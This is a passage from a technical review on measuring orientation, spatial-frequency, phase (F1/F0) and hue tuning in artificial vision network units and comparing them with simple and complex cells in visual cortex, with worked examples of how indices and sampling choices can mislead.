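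Frequency curves involve the same kind of choice. Jang and Tong averaged over all orientations, phases and positions before looking for the peak. This is simple, but for a unit with narrow orientation tuning, most of the orientations in the average barely drive it. Lima's group kept each unit's preferred orientation, averaged over phase, and fitted a difference of two Gaussians to the resulting curve. That function has seven parameters and the curve has only eight points, so a good fit provides little information about the unit. They tried five sets of starting values per unit and accepted any fit that explained at least 10% of the variance.

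### Orientation selectivity indices

The vector OSI treats each response as an arrow whose length is the response $r_k$ and whose direction is twice the orientation $\theta_k$, then adds the arrows together:

$$\mathrm{OSI} = \frac{\left|\sum_k r_k\, e^{2i\theta_k}\right|}{\sum_k r_k}$$

Orientations 0° and 180° are the same, and doubling the angle makes them point in the same direction. It also makes 0° and 90° point in opposite directions, so equal responses to them cancel. The index is 1 for a unit that responds to only one of the tested orientations and 0 for a unit that responds to all of them equally. Circular variance is one minus this index, so a low circular variance means high selectivity.

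The preferred-versus-orthogonal index uses only two points on the curve, the peak and the response 90° away from it:

$$\frac{r_{\text{pref}} - r_{\text{orth}}}{r_{\text{pref}} + r_{\text{orth}}}$$

Many papers call this the OSI as well. *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity* (Mazurek, Kager and Van Hooser, 2014) points out that other papers divide by $r_{\text{pref}}$ alone, so readers need to check the formula before comparing numbers.

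If a unit's responses at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135° are 10, 4, 2 and 4, the arrows for 45° and 135° cancel, and the other two leave 10 − 2 = 8. The responses add up to 20, so the vector OSI is 8/20 = 0.40. Adding 10 to every response leaves the arrow sum at 8 but raises the total to 60, so the index falls to 8/60 = 0.13. Subtracting the smallest response from each of the original four leaves 8, 2, 0 and 2, and the index rises to 8/12 = 0.67.

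| Responses | Vector OSI | Preferred versus orthogonal |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 4, 2, 4 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 20, 14, 12, 14 (10 added) | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 8, 2, 0, 2 (minimum subtracted) | 0.67 | 1.00 |

All three rows have the same shape and a peak-to-trough difference of 8. In a network, the constant can come from a bias or from the researcher's rescaling. *A Bayes-Markov Neuromorphic Model of Cortical Orientation Selectivity* (2026), for instance, rescales model responses from between −1 and 1 to between 0 and 1 before computing the two-point index. A unit with a response of 0.5 to its preferred orientation and −0.5 to the orthogonal one then has an index of 0.5, whereas without the rescaling the denominator would be zero.

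Lima's and Mohan's groups both subtract the minimum response, which makes the index usable for outputs that can be negative. However, the index then no longer reflects the size of the modulation. For example, responses of 100, 100, 100 and 100.01 become 0, 0, 0 and 0.01, which give a vector OSI of 1. An index computed this way needs to be reported with a measure of modulation size, such as the peak-to-trough difference as a fraction of the unit's response range on photographs.

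Mazurek and colleagues recommend the vector index because noise inflates it less. In their simulation of a cell with no orientation preference, the two-point index (in the version that divides by the preferred response alone) was 0.58 instead of zero after ten noisy trials per direction, because whichever orientation happened to have the highest average was treated as preferred. The vector index for the same data stayed small. This argument matters little for network units, which have no trial-to-trial noise. A better reason to use the vector index for them is that the two-point index uses only the responses at the preferred and orthogonal orientations. A unit with responses of 10, 10, 2 and 10 responds equally to three of the four orientations, yet its two-point index is 0.67, the same as in the example above, while its vector OSI is 0.25.

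The first attempts to score network channels this way are now mainly of historical interest. In *Why Are Deep Representations Good Perceptual Quality Features?*, Tariq, Tursun and colleagues (2018) showed gratings to VGG-16 and other image-classification networks and averaged each channel's output over the whole map. Their orientation score adds up the squared differences between the peak response and the response at each orientation. They combined it with a frequency score that gave more weight to the frequencies people see best, and found that high-scoring channels predicted human judgments of image quality better than low-scoring ones. Unlike the vector OSI, the orientation score stays the same when a constant is added to every response but changes when the responses are scaled. For the responses 10, 4, 2 and 4 it is 136, and doubling them raises it to 544. It therefore partly measures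 how strongly a channel responds, which may explain some of its success at predicting the judgments.

### Tuning width and the shuffle test

The vector OSI depends both on the width of the peak and on how far it rises above the rest of the curve. To measure the width alone, researchers fit a curve. The usual choice is the von Mises function, a bell curve for angles that wrap around:

$$r(\theta) = b + a\exp\left(\kappa\left[\cos 2(\theta - \theta_{\text{pref}}) - 1\right]\right)$$

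Here $b$ is the floor, $a$ the height of the peak above it, and $\kappa$ its sharpness. The curve is halfway between floor and peak where the exponential equals ½. Solving for the distance from the peak gives the half-width at half-maximum (HWHM):

$$\text{HWHM} = \tfrac{1}{2}\arccos\left(1 - \frac{\ln 2}{\kappa}\right)$$

With $\kappa = 2$, the half-bandwidth is ½ arccos(0.653), or 24.6°, and the full bandwidth is about 49°. Raising the floor lowers the vector OSI but doesn't change the bandwidth.

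Papers also differ in the height at which they measure a tuning curve's width. *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway* measures the half-width at 70.7% of the peak. The curve with $\kappa = 2$ and a floor of zero has a half-width of 17.1° at that height, compared with 24.6° at 50% of the peak.

Below $\kappa = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2$, about 0.35, the curve never falls to half its height, so the formula has no solution. Mohan's group set the cut-off at $\ln 2$, about 0.69, and recorded any unit below it as having a half-width of 90°. Units with $\kappa$ between 0.35 and 0.69 have half-widths between 45° and 90°, so the rule overstates their half-widths. The group describes such units as rare, so the effect on its averages is probably small.

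The last step is to test whether the selectivity could be accidental. Any variation between orientations makes the index positive, so a value above zero doesn't rule out chance. For neurons, Mazurek and colleagues check whether the vector sum points in the same direction on repeated trials. This test doesn't work for a network that gives the same response to the same stimulus every time.

Mohan's group shuffled the orientation labels instead. For each shuffle, they recomputed the index at all five frequencies and kept the largest value, as they had for the real curve. A unit counts as selective if fewer than 5% of the shuffled values reach its real value. If they had kept the largest value only for the real curve, the five chances to find a high index would have produced extra false positives.

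However, the test detects whether a unit's response varies in an orderly way with orientation, not how much it varies. Turning a grating by 5° changes the picture only slightly, so the response usually changes smoothly, whereas a shuffled curve jumps up and down. If 36 responses follow $1000 + 0.001\cos 2\theta$, the index is 0.5 after the minimum is subtracted, while shuffled copies give around 0.1, so the unit passes easily with a modulation of only one part in a million. An untrained network of the same design is therefore a more informative baseline than the 5% expected by chance.

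### How contrast changes tuning width

A negative bias acts as a threshold, so the measured width depends on contrast even though the filter stays the same. In the earlier example, the unit's total is −4 for plain grey and the best grating adds 10, so its output falls to half its peak where the filter's response is 70% of its maximum. If the filter's own orientation tuning is a Gaussian with a half-width of 23.5°, the measured half-width at full contrast is 16.9°. At half contrast, the best grating adds only 5, so the output peaks at 1 and falls to half that where the filter's response is 90% of its maximum. This reduces the measured half-width to 9.2°.

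Physiologists call this the iceberg effect, because only the part of the curve above the threshold is visible. *Asymmetric retinal direction tuning predicts optokinetic eye movements across stimulus conditions* provides direct evidence for it in the retina. When the contrast was five times lower, the spikes of direction-selective cells were more sharply tuned, but the direction selectivity of the voltage inside the cells did not change.

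Tuning width in V1 neurons mostly doesn't depend on contrast. According to *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding*, orientation tuning in cats has nearly the same width at every contrast, and inhibition from competing cells could explain why. *Sensory coding and contrast invariance emerge from the control of plastic inhibition* supports this explanation with simulations, in which tuning broadened with contrast in model networks with weak or no inhibition but kept a constant width in one with stronger inhibition. Most convolutional networks have no inhibitory connections of this kind, so a tuning width for one of their units means little unless the paper also gives the contrast. Lima's group measured responses at eight contrasts, but only at each unit's preferred orientation and frequency, so their measurements don't show whether the width changes.

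Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, studied contrast in whole networks by running nine tests from human vision research on 45 variants of large pretrained encoders. They compared the features for a test image, such as a faint Gabor patch, with those for a reference image by measuring the angle between the feature vectors. None of the encoders matched human sensitivity to faint patterns across frequencies, although some, including DINOv2, were most sensitive at intermediate frequencies. Agreement was closest for masking, where one pattern makes another harder to see. DINOv2 and OpenCLIP roughly followed the human masking curves and also came nearest to contrast constancy, the human tendency to see clearly visible stripes as equally strong whatever their width. Because the angle combines all of an encoder's features,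 these results don't show how any single unit responds to contrast. For low-contrast sweeps, the study also supports giving the network unrounded pixel values, because rounding to the usual 256 brightness levels can cause errors larger than the contrasts under test.

### Stride and padding artefacts

Researchers often average a channel's output over the whole map instead of reading one unit. This also averages over phase if different positions cover different parts of the stripes, but they may not when the layer skips pixels. AlexNet's first layer has a stride of 4, so vertical stripes with a period of 4 pixels look identical at every position, and the whole map responds to a single phase. For a rectified unit with zero bias, the map average can then be anything from 0 to the peak response $A$, depending on where the stripes start. If the same stripes are oblique, the positions cover many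 phases and the average is about $0.32A$. The channel can therefore seem to prefer or avoid vertical stripes because of the sampling alone. Averaging over four phases reduces the range to between $0.25A$ and $0.35A$, and taking their root mean square instead removes the variation.

Pooling layers cause the same problem. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) traces it to the stride. Taking the maximum at every position is harmless, but keeping only every second result always discards the same positions. The average response to a repeating signal can then depend on its phase. For example, taking the larger value from each successive pair in 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 gives 0, 1, 0, 1, which averages 0.5. If the signal is shifted by one place, every pair contains a 1, so the average is 1. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) proposes blurring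 the result before skipping positions. With a small blur, this signal gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 before the shift and 0.75 throughout after it, so both averages are 0.75. But the blur changes the network, so using more phases is better for measuring an existing one.

Padding, the band of zeros around the image, creates vertical and horizontal edges that aren't in the stimulus, because the stripes end abruptly at the border. *Mind the Pad* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2020) identifies padding as the main source of spatial bias in feature maps and shows that it can suppress responses enough to create blind spots in object detection. Part of the bias comes from uneven padding. A 3 × 3 filter that moves two pixels at a time across a 224-pixel image with one pixel of padding uses the zeros on the left but never reaches those on the right.

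This affects the average of a small map more than that of a large one, because the outermost ring makes up 27% of a 14 × 14 map but only 7% of a 55 × 55 one. Reading only the central unit, as Pospisil and colleagues did, avoids the problem as long as its receptive field stays inside the image. In a vision transformer, the patch borders also add vertical and horizontal structure throughout the image. An excess of units that prefer 0° or 90° may therefore come from the patch grid or from the many vertical and horizontal edges in photographs.

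### IRIS and orientation tuning in vision transformers

*IRIS*, published in August 2026, reports the broadest of these sweeps. A vision transformer turns each image patch into a list of numbers, called a token, and passes the tokens through a series of blocks. In every block, a step called attention mixes information between all the patches, so a unit's receptive field can be the whole image from the first block on. Mohan and colleagues recorded at nine relative depths, from the first block to the last, to compare models with different numbers of blocks. They used Gabor patches as stimuli, always at full contrast.

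It isn't obvious what counts as a unit in such a network, so they tried three definitions. Raw coordinates are the individual numbers in the residual stream, the running total that each block adds to. This choice is somewhat arbitrary, because rotating the whole set of coordinates and adjusting the weights to match would leave the network's behaviour unchanged. For example, if one coordinate responds with 10, 4, 2, 4 to the four orientations and another with 2, 4, 10, 4, both are tuned. Rotating the pair by 45° replaces them with their sum and difference, each divided by √2. The sum is proportional to 12, 8, 12, 8, which has a vector OSI of zero.

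MLP neurons are the outputs of the small network (a multilayer perceptron) inside each block. Each output passes through a nonlinear function separately, which fixes the coordinates. The third option is the features of a sparse autoencoder, which Mohan's group used as its main definition for counting selective units. They trained a separate autoencoder with 2,048 features for each model and block, using 256 photographs rotated at random so that the features wouldn't inherit the usual excess of vertical and horizontal edges. The training set is small, and the fixed number of features gives narrow models more features per coordinate than wide ones, so comparisons of counts between models of different widths are less certain than they look.

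For every type of unit, they averaged responses over patches before combining phases. A raw coordinate that simply follows the stripes is positive in some patches and negative in others, so its responses largely cancel in the average. Its index is then computed from what remains.

The biggest limitation of the IRIS sweep for studying Gabor-like units is its frequency range. By the printed formula, the frequencies run from 1 to $0.75 \times P/2$ cycles per image, where $P$ is the patch size in pixels. For 14-pixel patches, the five frequencies are roughly 1, 1.5, 2.3, 3.5 and 5.25 cycles per image, whereas Jang and Tong's grid runs from 4.48 to 112. On a 224-pixel image, the highest IRIS frequency is 0.023 cycles per pixel, or one cycle every 43 pixels, which is about three patches. Within a single patch, even this grating looks like a gradual change in brightness, so the sweep measures sensitivity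 to the direction of broad shading and can't reveal tuning to fine stripes.

Mohan's group chose the limit to stay below the frequency at which patches sample the stripes too coarsely, but the formula can exceed that frequency. A 224-pixel image is only seven 32-pixel patches across, so sampling becomes too coarse above 3.5 cycles per image, and the formula allows 12. If the limit were really in cycles per patch, the top frequency for 14-pixel patches would be 84 cycles per image, and the results would apply to much finer patterns.

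Besides measuring individual units, Mohan's group computed a representational similarity score for the whole population. The score correlates the difference in activations with the difference in orientation across all pairs of gratings. A high score means that gratings with similar orientations produce similar activations. Rotating the coordinates of the activation space doesn't change the score, so it doesn't depend on what counts as a unit.

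The results differed most between training objectives. In OpenCLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and DeiT III, which learns to classify, the score rose and then fell with depth. In DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn without labels by matching the outputs of two copies of a network, the score stayed high up to a relative depth of 0.6. In AIMv2, which learns to predict what comes next in a sequence, the score had collapsed by a relative depth of 0.1. In MAE, which learns to fill in hidden patches, the score was still rising at the last block. The share of selective autoencoder features was highest in the early blocks, and MAE kept the largest share in the deep blocks. Half-widths generally stayed between 15° and 40°, which the paper treats as typical of V1. These widths come only from features that passed the shuffle test, each measured at its most selective frequency, so they are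 biased towards sharp tuning.

Mohan and colleagues conclude that the objective matters more than the training data. Their control compares OpenCLIP with MetaCLIP, which has the same objective but different data, and with SigLIP 2, which differs in data, loss function and patch size. This is reasonable evidence within one family, but across families the objective and data change together. For example, MAE was trained on ImageNet, and OpenCLIP on about two billion captioned web images.

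Model size, which ranged from 22 million to over a billion parameters, made little difference. Within every family except AIMv2, the similarity curves nearly coincided when plotted against relative depth. The three versions of AIMv2 all have 24 blocks and differ only in width, so Mohan's group infers that extra depth preserves the orientation code while extra width changes it. But the small and base versions of DINOv2 both have 12 blocks and differ about fourfold in parameters, so they differ in width too, and the same is true of DeiT III. The curves overlap in both families, so something else about AIMv2 may be responsible.

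Saved checkpoints from one large OpenCLIP model show how the tuning of its MLP neurons develops during training. The early blocks were the most selective and reached their final state very early, while deeper blocks lost selectivity gradually. By the end of training, the early and middle blocks had more selective neurons than in the untrained network, and the deep blocks had fewer. This is the most convincing of the unit-level results, because the stimuli, architecture and definition of a unit stay the same and the untrained network provides the baseline.

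A layer can represent orientation accurately through many weakly tuned units, so a fall in tuning doesn't mean that the network has lost the information. Using a linear readout, Mohan's group could recover a grating's orientation from every layer of every model, with more than 95% of the variance explained, even where the similarity score had dropped. Lima and colleagues similarly found that, across their eight encoder designs, average orientation selectivity was only weakly related to how well a linear readout could classify orientation (r = 0.31, p = 0.053).

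The similarity score may also help in choosing the depth from which to start fine-tuning a model for new tasks. In six models, the score peaked at or near the best starting depth, and it was a better guide than eight other measures, including the share of selective units and the average OSI. Mohan and colleagues acknowledge two limits to the work as a whole. Gratings don't capture how these models handle orientation in natural images, and the measurements cover only orientation, not spatial frequency, colour contrast or motion.

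## Evidence from phase sweeps: simple-like and complex-like units

Orientation and frequency curves usually combine the responses to several phases into one number, while a phase sweep keeps them separate. The experimenter shows a grating at the unit's preferred orientation and spatial frequency, moves the stripes through one full cycle in small steps, and records the output at each step. Physiologists use the F1/F0 ratio to separate simple cells, whose responses rise and fall as the stripes pass, from complex cells, which respond at nearly every phase. Researchers have applied the same ratio to network units, where it can be misleading in ways that rarely matter for cells.

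### The F1/F0 ratio

Suppose the sweep uses $N$ evenly spaced phases $\varphi_k$ and the unit's responses are $r_k$. Then

$$F_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k r_k, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2}{N}\left|\sum_k r_k\, e^{-i\varphi_k}\right|$$

$F_0$ is the mean response, and $F_1$ is the amplitude of the best-fitting sine wave that completes one cycle per cycle of the grating. By convention, a cell is simple if $F_1/F_0$ is above 1 and complex if it is below 1. The usual reference for this rule is Skottun, De Valois and colleagues (1991), *Classifying simple and complex cells on the basis of response modulation*.

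Two idealized units show what the scale means. The first is a linear filter with zero bias followed by rectification, so its response is $\max(0, A\sin\varphi)$. It is active for half the cycle, and its mean over the whole cycle is $A/\pi$. Its first harmonic is

$$F_1 = \frac{1}{\pi}\int_0^{\pi} A\sin^2\varphi\; d\varphi = \frac{A}{2}$$

so the ratio is $\pi/2$, or about 1.57. The second is the energy model of a complex cell. It has two filters with the same orientation and frequency whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart, known as a quadrature pair. Their outputs are $A\cos\varphi$ and $A\sin\varphi$, and the model squares and adds them. The sum is $A^2$ at every phase, so $F_1$ and the ratio are both zero. For outputs that can't be negative, the highest possible ratio is 2, which a unit reaches if it responds at only one of the tested phases.

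Still gratings at successive phases replace the drifting gratings that physiologists use, as in *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1*. Testing a network that takes video as input requires drifting gratings.

### Where the ratio misleads

A linear unit can look complex-like if its output for plain grey is high. For example, the response $2 + \sin\varphi$ varies sinusoidally with the grating's phase, but $F_1$ is 1 and $F_0$ is 2, so the ratio $F_1/F_0$ is 0.5. More generally, if a unit's total before rectification is $B + A\sin\varphi$, the ratio after rectification is above 1 only if $A$ is larger than $B$, which means that the grating silences the unit for part of the cycle. For units like this, the cutoff at 1 separates those that the grating silences from those that it doesn't, although both kinds are equally linear.

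$A$ also grows with contrast. If the grating's contrast triples, the same unit's total becomes $2 + 3\sin\varphi$ and its ratio rises to 1.23, which makes it simple-like. Complex cells in cortex change in the opposite direction. According to *Synaptic Basis for Contrast-Dependent Shifts in Functional Identity in Mouse V1*, they follow the stripes more closely at low contrast than at high contrast in cats, monkeys and mice, and in mice the shift appears in the membrane potential as well as in the spikes. A drop in the number of spikes can raise the ratio by itself, so *Comparison of contrast-dependent phase sensitivity in primary visual cortex of mouse, cat* calculates how large that effect should be. In an example mouse cell, the observed ratio exceeded the calculated limit at every contrast below 100%. The label therefore depends partly on the stimulus for both cells and units.

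The next table gives the ratio for five response curves, with the range of each.

| Response | Lowest to highest value | F1/F0 |
|---|---|---|
| $\max(0, \sin\varphi)$ | 0 to 1 | 1.57 |
| $2 + \sin\varphi$ | 1 to 3 | 0.50 |
| $\lvert\sin\varphi\rvert$ | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| $\sin^2\varphi + \cos^2\varphi$ | 1 throughout | 0 |
| $\sin\varphi$ | −1 to 1 | undefined |

The ratio fails differently in the third row, where the response falls to zero twice per cycle but the ratio is the same as for the energy model. Moving a grating by half a cycle swaps its light and dark stripes, and any unit that gives the same response before and after the swap has an $F_1$ of zero, however much its response varies in between. A low ratio therefore shows that a unit's response does not depend on which stripes are light and which are dark, but the response may still depend on where the stripes are. The second harmonic,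 $F_2$, distinguishes the two cases, since $F_2/F_0$ is 0.67 for $|\sin\varphi|$ and zero for the energy model.

The last row shows a signed output, such as one read before rectification. Its mean is zero, so the ratio is undefined, and a tiny offset makes the ratio very large. For example, $0.01 + \sin\varphi$ has a ratio of 100. A negative mean makes the ratio negative, so a program that checks only whether the ratio is below 1 will label $-2 + \sin\varphi$ complex-like.

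Physiologists deal with a related problem by subtracting the cell's spontaneous firing rate from the mean. The network version is

$$\frac{F_1}{F_0 - \text{baseline}}$$

where the baseline is the output for plain grey. The energy model still scores zero. For $2 + \sin\varphi$ the denominator is now zero, so the score has no upper limit, which at least puts the unit on the right side of the cut. The drawback is that the scale no longer ends at 2. A rectified unit with $B = 0.5$ and $A = 1$ scores 1.32 without the subtraction and about 7.4 with it. A few such units can dominate an average, and scores from the two versions aren't comparable. A unit that the grating suppresses below its baseline gets a negative score. It is safest to report $F_1$, $F_0$ and the baseline separately.

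The number of phases tested also affects the score. With only four phases, as in the grids of Jang and Tong and of Mohan's group, a half-rectified linear filter whose true value is 1.57 scores anywhere from 1.41 to 2, depending on where its preferred phase lies relative to the tested ones. Eight phases narrow the range to 1.53–1.66 and sixteen to 1.56–1.59. The error doesn't push this filter across the cut, but it spreads out the histogram for reasons unrelated to the units. Four phases can also miss a unit with a strongly negative bias altogether, because it may respond over less than a quarter of the cycle.

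Finally, the score has to be computed from a single unit, because averaging a channel over its whole feature map can cancel $F_1$ even when the filters are purely linear.

### How networks build phase invariance

Image-classification networks rarely contain squaring, but they can approximate the energy model with rectified filters. Carandini (2006) illustrates a model of this kind that Movshon, Thompson and Tolhurst proposed for complex cells in 1978. It sums the outputs of four rectified filters whose phases are 90° apart. One pair of filters with opposite signs gives $A|\cos\varphi|$, and the other pair gives $A|\sin\varphi|$. The total varies only between $A$ and $1.41A$, and its F1/F0 ratio is zero.

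The "complex Gabor" units in InceptionV1's second layer have a similar arrangement, combining Gabor filters of opposite sign. Each unit has one weight per first-layer channel, with positive weights for several filters of similar orientation. These units respond to an edge whichever side is dark and tolerate small shifts in its position. The label comes from inspecting weights and images, not from measured F1/F0 ratios.

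The opposite-sign filter doesn't need to contribute much to bring the ratio below 1. If a second-layer unit with zero bias adds one rectified filter with weight 1 and its negative with weight $w$, the ratio is

$$\frac{F_1}{F_0} = \frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{1-w}{1+w}$$

This ratio equals 1 at $w = 0.22$. Such a unit responds 4.5 times as strongly to its preferred phase as to the opposite one, but any further increase in $w$ makes it complex-like. At $w = 1$ the ratio is zero, but the response still falls to zero between the two peaks unless filters with intermediate phases also contribute.

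Max pooling can also fill in the phases where a rectified unit is silent, because the stripes have a different phase at each position it covers. The effect depends on the spatial frequency. In AlexNet's first layer, neighbouring positions are 4 pixels apart and each pool covers three of them in each direction. With vertical stripes at 10 pixels per cycle, neighbouring positions are 0.4 cycles apart. For a half-rectified filter, the pooled response then never drops below 31% of its peak, and the F1/F0 ratio falls from 1.57 to 0.11. With 50 pixels per cycle, the phase is nearly the same at all three positions and the ratio is still 1.23. With 4 pixels per cycle, the phase is exactly the same and pooling has no effect. The same unit is complex-like for some gratings and simple-like for others, so a study should give the spatial frequency along with the ratio.

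### Slow features and information maximization

The studies that report the ratio for whole populations of units mostly test theories of how visual cortex develops. They show which training objectives produce phase invariance, although they don't use image classifiers.

Dähne, Wilbert and Wiskott (2014), in *Slow Feature Analysis on Retinal Waves Leads to V1 Complex Cells*, simulated retinal waves, the bursts of activity that spread across the retina before an animal can see. They then applied slow feature analysis, a method that finds functions of the input whose output changes as slowly as possible. The functions could include squares and products of pixel values as well as a linear term. Each unit had a 16 × 16 pixel receptive field, and they examined the 50 slowest units.

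In a grating sweep, 45 of the 50 units had an F1/F0 ratio below 1. Dähne and colleagues had subtracted the response to grey, so the outputs were signed. They therefore also computed the ratio from half-rectified outputs, which gave a different distribution. A real cell's firing rate can fall below its spontaneous level but not below zero, so the fairest comparison with cortex lies somewhere between the signed and half-rectified versions.

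The quadratic part of each unit's function is equivalent to a set of filters whose outputs are squared and weighted. In the most phase-invariant unit, the strongest filters were quadrature pairs of Gabor functions with nearly equal weights, as in the energy model. But only about half of the 50 units had such pairs, although 45 scored below 1.

If grey counts as zero, squaring a filter's output $A\cos\varphi$ gives $\tfrac{1}{2}A^2(1 + \cos 2\varphi)$, which is a constant plus a wave at twice the grating's frequency. $F_1$ therefore comes entirely from the linear term, and a unit with a single squared filter and no partner has a ratio of zero, even though its response disappears twice per cycle. The linear term is proportional to contrast and the quadratic term to contrast squared, so halving the contrast doubles the ratio computed from signed outputs, for example from 0.6 to 1.2. The ratio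 also rises at lower contrast in cortical complex cells.

A mean close to zero distorts orientation scores in the same way. Dähne's group used an index that divides the second harmonic of the orientation curve by the sum of that harmonic and the mean response. If inhibition and excitation cancel so that the mean is zero, the index reaches its maximum however weak the tuning is. The units averaged 68.7 on a scale of 0 to 100, and some scored above 90, higher than any real cell the group knew of.

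Tanaka and Nakamura (2013) obtained phase invariance from a different objective in *Information maximization principle explains the emergence of complex cell-like neurons*. They trained 400 filters on patches of photographs and split each filter into two rectified units with opposite signs. A second layer of 400 units then learned weights that maximized the entropy of the outputs, a measure of how much they vary from picture to picture. After learning, the two units in a pair had similar weights, although the training did not require them to be equal.

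Almost all the second-layer units were complex-like, and one example had a ratio of 0.02. When Tanaka and Nakamura shuffled the weights at random, most ratios were above 1. The shuffled network had the same number of layers and the same rectification, so this is good evidence that the learned weights produced the effect. It is less clear how well the units match real complex cells, many of which have ratios above 0.5. Equal weights on opposite-sign filters are enough to make $F_1$ zero, so the very low ratios are weak evidence that the responses were flat. Tanaka and Nakamura also scaled the ratio so that a half-rectified sine wave scores 2 instead of $\pi/2$, which means their cut at 1 corresponds to 0.79 on the usual scale. This difference matters more for the shuffled units near the cut than for the trained units near zero.

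### Networks that predict video

The hierarchical model in *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway* was trained on wildlife films and consists of four small networks, called stacks. The first stack predicts the next frame from the previous five, and each later stack predicts the future activity of the one below. Unlike the energy model, it contains no squaring, so any phase invariance has to come from the learned weights and rectification.

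With drifting gratings, the orientation-tuned units in the second stack were mostly simple-like, and the share of complex-like units grew in later stacks. Pooled over stacks two to four, the ratios formed two peaks, as they do in macaque V1. The median circular variance was 0.47 for simple-like units, close to the macaque figure of 0.45. For complex-like units it was 0.85, compared with 0.66 in macaques, so these units were much less selective for orientation than real complex cells.

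The selection of units weakens the comparison. The analysis excluded units that barely responded to gratings: 17 of 100 in the second stack, 99 of 200 in the third and 286 of 400 in the fourth. The trend towards complex-like responses therefore describes less than a third of the last stack. Only units with a ratio above 1 also had to resemble a Gabor function to be included, which can change the relative size of the two peaks.

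*Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction as a model of the mammalian dorsal visual pathway* (Klavinskis-Whiting, King and Harper, 2026) added connections within each level and feedback from higher levels to lower ones. The network has three groups of units, which the paper compares with V1, V2 and the motion area MT. After training, 800 units were active in the first group, 97 in the second and 42 in the third. The mean F1/F0 ratios were 0.53, 0.48 and 0.45. The macaque means are higher (0.79 in V1 and 0.63 in V2), but they also fall from V1 to V2.

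The first group contained both simple-like and complex-like units. In a purely feedforward version with the same objective, the first group had only simple-like units, and complex-like ones appeared in the second. Recurrence can therefore produce complex-like responses without an extra layer, but the feedforward version lacks both the local connections and the feedback, so this comparison doesn't show which of them is responsible. The objective evidently matters too, because a recurrent network trained to reproduce its current input instead of predicting the next one had two weak peaks in the first group, and most of its second group scored above 1.

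### Whether simple and complex cells are two classes

Many recordings show two groups. In primate V1, *Contrast Adaptation Contributes to Contrast-Invariance of Orientation Tuning of Primate V1 Cells* reports two peaks with a gap at 1 after subtracting the spontaneous rate. *Binocular Neurons in Parastriate Cortex* reports peaks at 0.2–0.6 and 1.6–2.0 in a small sample of 20 simple and 17 complex cells from cats.

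Mechler and Ringach argued in 2002 that two peaks don't require two kinds of cell. A neuron fires only when its membrane potential crosses a threshold, and this alone can turn a single broad distribution into one with two peaks. For example, suppose the membrane potentials of four cells each rise 10 millivolts above rest at the best phase, and that firing starts at 4 millivolts above rest and then grows in proportion to the excess. If the ratios of modulation to mean in their membrane potentials are 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2, the ratios in their firing rates are 0.5, 1.15, 1.48 and 1.62. Three of the four cells now lie close together above the cut, because the ratio for firing rates cannot exceed 2.

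Recordings support the first step of this argument. Carandini and Ferster (2000), in *Membrane Potential and Firing Rate in Cat Primary Visual Cortex*, compared the two signals in the same cells and found that the spike threshold sharpened the distinction between simple and complex cells. *A comprehensive data-driven model of cat primary visual cortex* reproduces the whole effect in a simulation. As in recordings, the distribution of the ratios has two peaks when they are computed from spikes and one when they are computed from membrane potentials.

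Rectification in a network acts like the threshold in a neuron. Two peaks in a histogram of rectified units, like those in the temporal-prediction models, are therefore weak evidence for two kinds of unit. A better test uses the totals before rectification. The ratio is unsuitable for these because their mean can be close to zero, but a plot of $F_1$ against the change in the mean from baseline can show whether the units form two clusters.

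One reply is that the labels still match a difference in anatomy. In cats, simple cells are most common in layer 4 of the cortex and complex cells in layers 2 and 3, and the simulated cells divide in the same way. A threshold can exaggerate the difference between these layers but doesn't explain why it exists. What happens before the threshold has been harder to settle. Fournier, Monier and colleagues still treated it as an open question whether the two types of cell receive different kinds of synaptic input (*Hidden Complexity of Synaptic Receptive Fields in Cat V1*). Other measures can help, since they don't share the ratio's upper limit. Besides the modulation of the response to a moving grating, Dean and Tolhurst (1983) measured how separate the excitatory and inhibitory regions are and how fully each region adds up the light that falls on it (*On the distinctness of simple and complex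 cells in the visual cortex of the cat*).

Nguyen, Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating receptive fields of simple and complex cells in early visual cortex*, avoided both gratings and the ratio. They fitted a small convolutional network to each cat neuron's responses to photographs. The network applies one filter at many positions, passes each output $x$ through an adjustable rectifier, and adds up the results under a Gaussian envelope. The rectifier leaves positive values alone and multiplies negative ones by a fitted number $\alpha$, which is the same as

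$$G(x) = \frac{1+\alpha}{2}\,x + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\,|x|$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the rectifier has no effect and the model is a linear filter, as for a simple cell. At $\alpha = 0$ the model sums half-rectified filter outputs. At $\alpha = -1$ the rectifier outputs $|x|$, so light and dark count equally. The model applies the firing threshold in a separate, later step, so $\alpha$ is an estimate of what the cell does before the threshold.

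The values of $\alpha$ varied continuously, with no significant sign of two peaks in 104 neurons from area 17, the cat's V1 (p = 0.45), or in 64 from the neighbouring area 18 (p = 0.83). In the 29 neurons that Nguyen and colleagues also tested with gratings, $\alpha$ correlated at 0.84 with the F1/F0 ratio, so the two measure much the same property.

This supports a continuum, though not conclusively. The samples are modest, and errors in estimating $\alpha$ would blur two peaks into one. Those errors are probably larger for complex cells, whose responses varied more from trial to trial. A single response to the photographs explained about 15% of the variance in the average of the others for complex cells, compared with 35% for simple cells. Fitting the same model to noise-free network units would show more clearly whether a layer contains two groups.

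## Evidence from colour sweeps: hue tuning and opponency

A colour sweep tests whether a unit distinguishes colours such as red and green, which grey gratings can't show. The experimenter fills the whole image with one colour, records the unit's response, and repeats this around the colour wheel. The resulting curve shows the unit's hue tuning. Comparing it with a baseline response shows whether the unit is opponent, meaning that some colours raise its output and others lower it.

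### The hue sweep and the test for opponency

Harris and colleagues used 360 hues, one per degree, from the HSL system, which describes a colour by hue, saturation and lightness. They kept saturation at 1 and lightness at 0.5, so one of the three channels (red, green, blue) is always fully on, another is off, and the third varies. Red is (1, 0, 0), yellow at 60° is (1, 1, 0), green at 120° is (0, 1, 0), and cyan, blue and magenta follow in steps of 60°.

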